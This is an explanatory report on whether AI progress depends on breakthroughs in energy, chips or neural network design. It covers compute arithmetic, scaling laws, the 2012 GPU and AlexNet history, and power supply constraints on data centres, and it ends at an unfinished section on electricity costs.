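# Whether AI progress needs breakthroughs in energy, chips or the design of neural networks

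## What AI progress depends on, and what counts as a breakthrough

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly built on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. The best known are the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training and running them takes very large numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to power them, so progress in AI depends partly on industries that AI researchers do not control. Some people say that the next advance has to wait for a new source of energy, such as fusion, or a new kind of chip. Others say that more computing will not help much, however cheap it gets, because today's networks lack something that only a new idea can supply. Testing these claims requires different kinds of evidence.

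### Training and running a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The computer turns an input, such as text, into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers stored in the network, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output. The stored numbers are called parameters, and large models have many billions of them. An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

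At the start, the parameters are random and the guesses are useless. In training, the computer runs existing text through the network (the forward pass) and measures the error in its guesses. This measure is called the loss, and it is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. The computer then works back through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. In pretraining, developers repeat this over a significant share of all the text on the internet. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass.

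The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the usual rule for counting them. The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and inference about 2. A model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations for each token it generates, or about 100 trillion for a 700-token reply.

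Almost all of these operations are part of multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Most of the steps don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), can do them at the same time. When the matrices double in width and height, the arithmetic grows eightfold but the data to move grows only fourfold, so the GPU spends more of its time calculating and less waiting for data.

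Each operation uses a little energy, which ends up as heat. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that recent frontier training runs took around 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). A single modern GPU would need roughly 8,000 years for that, so companies use hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once. Training the final version of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

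### The compute formula

The amount of computing in a training run, its training compute, is a product of four terms:

**compute (FLOP) = power (watts) × energy efficiency (FLOP per joule) × utilisation × time (seconds)**

A watt is one joule per second, so power times time gives energy, and energy times efficiency (in operations per joule) gives the number of operations. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves, is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

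A data centre with 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, about what a million US homes use, could run about 570,000 chips of the class of NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, but the site must also power the servers' other components, the switches between servers, and cooling. Epoch AI estimates these overheads at factors of 1.53, 1.14 and 1.4, which multiply to 2.44, or roughly 2.5, so each H100 accounts for about 1,750 watts. NVIDIA lists the chip's speed in a number format common in training as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that speed relies on a shortcut that skips half of the multiplications. Without the shortcut, each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

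The efficiency of the site as a whole is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second divided by 1,750 watts, or 5.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

10⁹ × (5.7 × 10¹¹) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The overhead is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI calculated it for a newer generation of NVIDIA systems at peak load. For H100 servers, its database uses a factor of about 2, which would raise the result to 2.5 × 10²⁷. The example is close to a real site. According to Epoch AI, the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s with about 1.1 GW of power.

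So one such site could, in a little over three months, do twenty times the 10²⁶ FLOP that Ostrovsky gave in July 2026. The margin is smaller for the very largest runs. Epoch AI's largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both figures are outsiders' estimates. Sites as large as the one in the example now exist. According to Epoch AI's records, the largest data centre passed the example's 570,000 H100s in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest in November at the equivalent of 1.5 million. Training runs use less compute than these data centres could deliver, partly because companies also want the chips for serving users and running experiments. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky shows figures, the final training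 run took less than a quarter of the compute used for research and development.

Two of the four terms are near their limits. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise from 40% by at most a factor of 2.5. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027.

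AI builders have lately got more of their growth in computing capacity from extra electricity than from more energy-efficient chips. Since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power has therefore grown about 2.3-fold a year and capacity about 3.3-fold, which implies that efficiency has improved about 1.4-fold a year. This agrees with the 40% annual improvement in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

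Better methods can also do the work of extra chips. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, describes a well-known case. Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much text, and the smaller model did better. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and it gives a fifth term:

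**effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency**

A new method that reaches the same result with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls severalfold each year, with very wide error bars, and attributes much of the gain to better training data.

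### Scaling laws

What does a developer get for more compute? For pretraining the answer is unusually regular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form of a scaling law:

**L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)**

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss, called the excess loss, shrinks. The excess loss falls by the same percentage every time C grows by the same multiple. The law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, which let developers forecast the performance of a model from a series of models trained with much less compute.

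The exponent is small. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) uses 0.063 for illustration. With that value, doubling the compute cuts the excess loss by about 4%, and multiplying it by ten cuts it by about 14%. Halving the excess loss takes some 60,000 times as much compute, and halving it again takes another 60,000-fold increase. Adding a fixed number of chips every year therefore soon achieves very little, and steady progress requires multiplying compute repeatedly. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a 60,000-fold increase takes just under seven years.

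Lu turns this into an argument about efficiency, using the equation power × time = compute ÷ efficiency. Efficiency here covers everything that lowers the energy needed for a given amount of model work: chips, number formats, network design and the running of the whole system. If a developer uses the same amount of energy every year and efficiency never improves, total compute after ten years is only eleven times the starting amount, and Lu's formula predicts that excess loss falls by 14%. The fall is 25% if efficiency doubles every two years, and 31% if it doubles every 16 months, a rate that earlier researchers measured for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019. Lu concludes that repeated doublings of efficiency "are not optional".

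This argument rests on a formula rather than a measurement, and it assumes a fixed energy budget, which no leading developer has kept to. Developers can also increase power, but that alone would bring limited gains. If efficiency, training time and methods stayed the same, a run with half the excess loss of a 1 GW run would need 60,000 GW. All of US industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025. Lu's word "required" is too strong over a few years, but it is hard to avoid over a few decades.

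The shape of the law is more reliable than its exact numbers. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.063, halving the excess loss takes about 1,000 times the compute, not 60,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local description that can change from one experimental setting to another, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recounts how reliance on small runs led major scaling studies to disagree. Users also care about capability rather than loss. *Universal scaling law* (2026) cites similar laws for accuracy on tasks and for the share of problems that a model solves, so capability does respond to compute in many cases that researchers have studied. Researchers have to measure case by case how much capability a given fall in loss brings.

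### Three claims about what will run out

People who say that AI is about to hit a limit may mean that the power term will stop growing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a version of this claim when he said that AI needs an energy breakthrough. A shortage of chips or memory has the same effect, because extra power adds no compute without hardware to use it. Others may mean that the efficiency term will stop growing. The researcher Tim Dettmers, for example, argues that chips are near their physical limit. Still others may mean that more effective compute will stop improving capability.

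Power and chip efficiency multiply together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If chip efficiency stopped improving, builders could keep the recent pace at the largest sites by raising power 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. That would be hard and expensive, but the difference is one of degree. Better algorithms could also fill part of the gap. Showing that chips are near a limit is therefore not enough to show that AI will slow down.

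The claim about capability is that networks are limited in intelligence, not in computation. If that is right, more power plants and better chips will not help. The scaling law already includes diminishing returns, but this claim goes further: some ability, such as coping with situations unlike anything in the training data, does not improve along the scaling curve at all. A falling loss cannot refute this, because loss mostly measures how well a model predicts text that resembles its training text. Rising test scores are not enough to refute it either. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. The first reasoning models (LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, and since then the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. Believers in scaling see this as faster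 progress than ever, while sceptics can reply that the speed-up came with a new method. Settling the disagreement requires checking which abilities people said were missing and whether later models had them.

### Breakthroughs and build-outs

In this report, a breakthrough is a new technology or method that did not exist in usable form when someone called it necessary. A fusion plant that sells electricity would be one. A build-out adds more of a technology that already works, such as gas turbines, chip factories or data centres. The difference matters for forecasting because engineers know roughly how long a build-out takes (about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre, by Epoch AI's estimate) and what it costs. Nobody knows how long a breakthrough will take or what it will cost, and it may never come.

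The line between new technology and improvements to existing technology is not always sharp. Chips that get 40% more efficient each year involve plenty of invention, but they count here as improvements because each generation is a better version of the last. A chip that computed with light and could train a frontier model would count as new. Methods are harder to classify than machines because a method that seems new is often an old one that finally had enough compute to work.

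Any claim that AI is waiting for a breakthrough raises four questions:

1. What did people say was missing?
2. Did anyone supply it?
3. If so, did it come from new technology or from more of the old?
4. Did AI progress wait for it?

By the standard used here, AI progress had to wait for an advance if training compute or measured capability fell below its earlier trend and recovered only once the advance arrived. If both kept rising without it, the advance may still have been useful, but AI progress did not need it in those years.

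## How graphics chips made neural networks work in 2012

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two graphics cards made for video games, and the network won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Much of their method was more than twenty years old. This is the clearest past case in which progress in AI had to wait for another industry, although hardware was not the only thing missing. AI researchers had disagreed since the 1970s about whether they needed faster machines.

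### The dispute over raw power

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued that AI was making disappointing progress because computers were about a million times too slow. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on a whole image of a million pixels. The PDP-10, a common machine in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of an image. He also made a separate estimate from the number of neurons in the brain and how often they can fire, which gave about a million.

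Moravec compared AI with flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design, but with enough power "a shingle will fly", and engineers can improve the wings afterwards by experiment. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, at which point a machine equal to the brain would cost a million dollars.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. He conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. His sharpest objection used Moravec's own numbers, by which a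 newer PDP-10 could fully process one image in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, he argued, someone should already have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, though very slowly.

Three decades later, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough. He argued that a program can do only what its designers understand well enough to put into it, so if it needs enormous amounts of computation, they have not understood the task. In his later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allows that this view may be plausible for reasoning but calls it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

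### Why chips for games suit neural networks

A layer consists of units, each with its own parameters. If each unit's parameters form one column of a matrix, the layer's arithmetic becomes a single matrix multiplication. Training programs process examples in batches, so the inputs form a matrix too. The backward pass needs two more multiplications of about the same size, so it takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. One multiplication carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other calculates how to change each parameter.

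Video games need similar arithmetic. For every frame, the computer multiplies the positions of thousands of points by small matrices and then works out the colours of about a million pixels, most of them independently. An ordinary processor (a CPU) devotes much of its area to fast local memory and circuits that manage complicated sequences of instructions. Makers of graphics chips used that area for more arithmetic units instead. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its graphics chips, which made the chips much easier to use for other work.

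Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured the gain. They trained single layers of a deep belief network, a type of neural network that learns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They compared an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores, with the dual-core CPU in the same computer, which ran well-optimised matrix software. These are the times for a million training examples:

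| Layer size (inputs × units) | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13× |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16× |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68× |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73× |

Large matrices gained most because they gave the GPU enough independent work to keep all its cores busy. A network made of many small matrices ran only about ten times faster. Copying data to and from the card also limited speed. It took up 99.5% of the roughly 20 milliseconds needed to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the parameters on the card and sent over training examples in large batches.

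These methods cut the training time for a network of about 100 million parameters from several weeks to around a day. The earlier networks of the same type surveyed in the paper had fewer than 4 million. The experiments measured speed and did not test whether the larger networks would be any better at a task.

### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a convolutional network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. In a convolutional layer, the computer slides a small grid of parameters, called a filter, across the image and calculates a weighted sum at each position. The layer uses the same filter across the whole image, so it needs far fewer parameters than one in which every unit has a separate connection to every pixel. AlexNet's first layer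 had 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. Four more convolutional layers followed, then three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. The network had about 60 million parameters.

The training set was 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million images that people had labelled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one NVIDIA GTX 580, a gaming card that sold for about $500. The researchers put half of the network on each of two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

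They entered a variant of the network in ImageNet's 2012 competition. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features.

Most of the network's design was old. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had already trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits using backpropagation, the technical name for the backward pass. GPU training also predated 2012. Raina and colleagues cite a 2006 paper that used graphics chips to train convolutional networks on documents. Krizhevsky's contribution to GPU training was a very fast program for convolution and the other training steps, which the team published. The large dataset was also recent. Most earlier collections of labelled images had only tens of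 thousands of images.

The team also combined several newer changes to the network and its training:

- They used rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones alone. On a smaller test, a network with these units reached a 25% training error six times faster than one with the traditional type.
- They used dropout, a technique that switches off each unit with a probability of one half at every training step, in two of the fully connected layers. The remaining units cannot rely on particular partners, so the network is less likely to overfit, that is, to memorise its training images instead of learning general features.
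- They trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. Without these, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

### Was hardware the missing piece?

McCarthy's nine-hour objection can be tested on AlexNet. The network needs about 1.4 billion operations to classify one image. Training triples that by adding a backward pass, and it went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, for a total of roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second. If each instruction performed one operation and its tiny memory were not a limit, it would have taken 24 minutes to classify an image and about 15,000 years to train the network. Computers of the 1970s were therefore fast enough to run such a program, as McCarthy thought, but far too slow to produce it by training. He had assumed that people would write it.

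By 2012 training a large network on ordinary processors was slow but no longer hopeless. AlexNet took about 11 days of GPU time, counting both cards. If a GPU was 10 to 70 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, as in the 2009 measurements, one such CPU would have needed between four months and two years. This is a rough estimate, because both kinds of chip had improved since 2009. A large company could also have used a cluster of computers. *Building High-Level Features* (Le et al., 2012) describes a network that Google trained on such a cluster, using frames from YouTube videos. According to the paper, researchers usually shrank their datasets and networks to finish training in a practical time, which undermined what the networks could learn. GPUs let a university group train large networks and, just as important, try many versions to see which changes helped.

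There is also a good case for crediting data and method. Competitors in the 2012 contest all had the same training images, and anyone could buy the same graphics cards, yet only one team got its error rate below 16%. A 60-million-parameter network trained on a few tens of thousands of images would mostly have memorised them. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the deep learning breakthrough to three developments that came together, including better algorithms, and suggests free, high-quality software as a possible fourth.

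But some of these ingredients depended on others. Rectified linear units and dropout each take a few lines of code, and researchers would probably have found something like them in 1990 if they had been able to train large networks. Because nobody could, few had reason to look. ImageNet, by contrast, depended on the web and cheap online labour, so faster chips would not have supplied it. It seems most likely that large neural networks for vision needed affordable parallel computing and labelled images, and that most of the new methods followed once both were available. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further progress of this kind, writing that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

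The GPU was partly a breakthrough and partly a build-out. No cheap, programmable chip with hundreds of cores existed in usable form in 1976 or 1989. But the GPU was an improved version of a product that millions of people were already buying for games, and AI researchers only had to write software for it. Moravec was right that AI lacked computing power and that falling prices would supply it, but he was wrong to expect this within ten years.

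### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) draws a more general argument from the long neglect of convolutional networks. In Hooker's terms, a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ideas that don't suit the available tools look like failures, and people stop working on them. Hooker calls the period before GPUs the "lost decades" of neural networks and treats their rescue by gaming hardware as a fluke. She also warns that the problem may be getting worse, because chips designed for today's networks make it more expensive to try anything else.

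Tsetlin machines are a current example of a method that fits graphics chips badly. They learn rules built from logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, which are very simple for a computer. *FastOmniTMAE* (2026) reports that a GPU version still performed poorly compared with neural networks, even on a high-end NVIDIA H100 system. Most of the chip's circuits multiply and add, so they sit idle while a small part does the logic. Barham and Isard (2019) argue in *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* that software is also an obstacle. Engineers tune a small set of large standard operations so heavily, they argue, that anything built from other operations runs slowly, which discourages people from trying it.

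None of this shows that the neglected methods are better. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies Hooker's argument to the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, says that good hardware fit helped the transformer dominate but that this does not prove its rivals were superior. Suiting the hardware is also a real advantage. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), which proposes chips that compute in other ways, says that matrix-heavy methods were able to scale because they suited GPUs. In the blog Computer Architecture Today, the Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg give the case for concentrating on one kind of hardware, since every improvement then helps everyone, but they also note that nobody has shown that all aspects of intelligence reduce to matrix multiplication.

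The lottery argument is hard to test because there are no large-scale results for a method that nobody has tried at scale. But long before AlexNet, when training convolutional networks on large photographs would have taken weeks, they were already among the best methods for small problems such as recognising handwritten digits and detecting faces. This suggests that a promising method that suits GPUs badly today should also beat ordinary networks on small problems, where slow hardware matters less. If it doesn't, unsuitable hardware is a weak explanation for its lack of success.

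Even a method that passed this test would cost more to try than neural networks did in 2012. The Toronto group could test its idea on two graphics cards from a shop. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg observe that if an idea needs a new kind of chip, its backers first have to raise enough money to build one.

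## Sam Altman's claim that AI needs an energy breakthrough

In January 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman told an audience in Davos that AI would consume vastly more power than people expected. "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," he said, according to Dastin in *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough*. He meant nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms together, or radically cheaper solar power with storage. Sloan (2024), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot*, reports that he also allowed for "something at massive scale".

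Altman had invested in these technologies himself, including $375 million in the fusion company Helion in 2021. He also backed the nuclear start-up Oklo and the solar start-up Exowatt. Exowatt hoped to sell electricity for one cent per kilowatt-hour (kWh), when US industry paid about eight cents. Raul Martynek, who runs the data centre company DataBank, told Sloan he expected such projects to have no real impact within three to five years.

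Altman's phrase "get there" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. The version of his claim worth testing is that AI progress would stall without a new source of energy. He has also made a weaker claim, telling Congress that the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI. That could be true even if ordinary power plants can supply all the energy AI needs.

### How much power AI uses

At the end of 2023, AI data centres in North America had about 3 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. Two years later, AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW, which Epoch AI compares with the peak demand of New York State. Single sites have also grown. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a research institute of the US power industry, puts the cluster that trained GPT-4 at 22 megawatts (MW) and xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, two years later, at about 150 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data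 centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the largest site in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware alone.

The record for power at a single site may not keep doubling every ten months. At that pace it would reach about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028. Among projects already under construction, Epoch AI expects the largest by then to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2.26 GW. A project that has not started construction could still reach 3.6 GW in time, since the fastest builders reach 1 GW about a year after they start.

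Forecasts for 2030 have also risen. In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI thought more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the US was plausible by then. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that US demand could reach 100 GW if the trend continued. That is high even against the main forecasts for all US data centres, including those that don't run AI, which Mytton compares in *AI data center energy in 2026*. The highest of these, from EPRI, is 793 billion kWh in 2030, an average draw of about 90 GW.

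### What one training run would need

Seven months after Altman's remark, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. At that pace, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The study's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including overheads, the cluster drew 27 MW.

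The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but three trends reduce the power it needs:

- Chips would be about four times as energy-efficient.
- A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would roughly double efficiency again.
- Training would last about three times as long, which spreads the same energy over more days.

Together these give a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 leaves about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or roughly 6 GW.

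Epoch AI then used power companies' plans to estimate that US data centres could grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to training, it would have about 8 GW for one run, spread over several sites. The estimate ranged from 2 to 45 GW, and Epoch AI expected power to run short before anything else did. Still, the central estimate of supply was above the estimate of need, and it included no new source of energy.

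The supply side of this forecast now looks too cautious. If half of the world's AI capacity is in the US, as Epoch AI assumed in 2025, the country had about 15 GW at the end of that year and was already halfway to the 2030 figure.

The estimated power requirement has risen too. The 2025 forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI puts the largest training run in 2030 at 4–16 GW. The estimate is higher mainly because developers have less room to lengthen their runs, so they need more power to do the same work in less time. The forecast covers only demand, and Epoch AI warned that the upper end might not be feasible.

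### Why a grid connection takes years

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the US has enough electricity for AI but has difficulty delivering it to data centres. To connect one, a developer first sends a request to the organisation that runs the regional grid. Engineers there simulate the flow of power at the hour of highest demand, with the new site added, to find lines that would overload, then quote the developer a price for the upgrades. A developer who accepts gets a second study, of the physical connection, and a second price. The two sides then sign an agreement, and the local power company starts building.

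Power plants go through the same steps in a separate queue. For plants that signed agreements in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months, and construction came after that. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that US power projects opening in 2025 had taken a median of five years from request to operation, up from under 20 months in 2005.

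The queue is slow partly because most of the requests in it are speculative. A request costs little, so developers file several for one project and see which comes through. Since 2000 they have withdrawn 72% of requests to connect. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies for projects further back, because those studies assumed that the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. In October 2025 data centres waiting to join the main Texas grid had asked for 143.5 GW, though that grid's record demand was 85.9 GW. In Ohio, 68% of the requests that one power company held in 2024 came from developers who did not control any land for the site.

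Equipment also causes delays. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, a new transformer, the device that converts electricity from one voltage to another, can take up to two years, and a long-distance transmission line takes about ten. Gas turbines ordered now would arrive after 2030.

Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, explain why turbine makers have not expanded. Turbine blades have to survive extreme heat, so each is made from a single crystal of nickel alloy, and only four companies in the West produce them. Earlier crashes have also made the manufacturers wary of expanding. General Electric shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, during a boom partly fuelled by the early internet, but less than 10 GW a year between 2017 and 2022. Its successor is raising output to 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories.

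Overcoming these obstacles doesn't require a new invention. Electrical transformers, transmission lines and turbines have existed for decades, and the US installed a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Demand for electricity then stayed flat for so long that the industry "got out of practice", the consultant Rob Gramlich told Osmonbekov.

### Power plants at the data centre

xAI was the first company to avoid the queue on a large scale. When Colossus 1 opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the Memphis grid, enough for about 5% of its chips. xAI rented 16 MW gas turbines, small enough for ordinary trucks to deliver, and added 34 gas engines on trailers. Renting let it skip the manufacturers' waiting lists. According to Ostrovsky, the company brought 140 MW online in 122 days.

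The turbines also exposed people living nearby to more air pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, and these reportedly had no pollution controls. In a 2025 analysis for *TIME*, University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of the gas spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near the site after the turbines arrived. xAI put the power plant for its next data centre, Colossus 2, just across the border in Mississippi, which allowed "temporary" turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

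Other companies have copied the method. They can choose between several kinds of generator, for which Pandey and colleagues gave these figures at the end of 2025:

| Generator | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine adapted from a jet engine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 2–4 weeks |
| Large piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | up to 10 months for the heaviest |
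| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | a few weeks |

The turbines take 18–36 months to deliver and the engines take 15–24 months, which is longer than they take to install. Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of by burning it. They cost about twice as much, but they release little pollution apart from carbon dioxide, so permits are easier to get.

A site without a grid connection also needs its own spare generators and a way to handle sudden changes in load. One campus in Texas is installing 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing hardware, partly in case some engines fail and partly to run its cooling. The load changes suddenly because thousands of chips in a training run start and stop calculating together. At Colossus 1 it jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb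 the swings. Batteries are much less useful as a main supply, since they typically run down within two to four hours.

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generators at AI data centres, including 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. But they expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of US computing hardware by the end of the year. So far the grid has powered most of the growth in AI, through connections that companies secured in 2022 and 2023, before the rush.

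### Spare hours on the grid

Power companies build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cut its consumption in those hours could use capacity that already exists. Ostrovsky gives an estimate of 76 GW for the extra room the US grid would have if data centres reduced their yearly energy use by 0.25% in this way. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report for a figure of roughly 100 GW that could be added without new power plants or lines. Either amount would cover most of the demand Ostrovsky thinks possible by 2030.

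Cutting power use by a quarter of one percent over a year means going 22 hours without power, or 88 hours at three-quarters power. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* lists the industry's reliability standards. The lowest allows about 29 hours of downtime a year, so it would permit a 22-hour shutdown. The most common standard allows only 1.6 hours. A company can pause a training run and resume it later, but chatbot users expect an answer at once.

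Mytton, in *AI's power problem*, calls flexible computing "mostly unworkable", and Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy. On-site generators make it easier, because a site can disconnect from the grid for an afternoon without switching off its chips. Osmonbekov reports that some data centres may have to accept connections that the power company can interrupt when supplies are tight. The estimates of 76 and 100 GW are best read as upper limits, because spare power in a region doesn't help a site whose local lines are full. They do show that the grid is short of power mostly at peak hours.

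### Training one model at several sites

A developer that cannot get 5 GW of power in one place might get 1 GW in each of five places. Training adjusts the model's parameters only once per batch of examples, so several data centres can each process part of a batch, calculate adjustments from it, and combine their results before the next batch begins.

The distance between data centres slows training, but very large runs would still be possible. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km fibre-optic loop joining the main US data centres. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each exchange needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. That allows about 240 million updates to the model in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the run could reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 300 times the size of the run Epoch AI expected for 2030.

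The amount of data is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single high-end network switch would need about five seconds for each trip round the loop, which would cap the training run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install many switches and more fibre, at a small cost compared with that of the chips. With the links that Epoch AI expected by 2030, the cap would be between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

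Developers have already synchronised training between sites 15–50 miles apart, according to EPRI. In October 2025 Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but nobody has built such a network. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, because one large site is simpler to operate.

### What electricity costs next to chips

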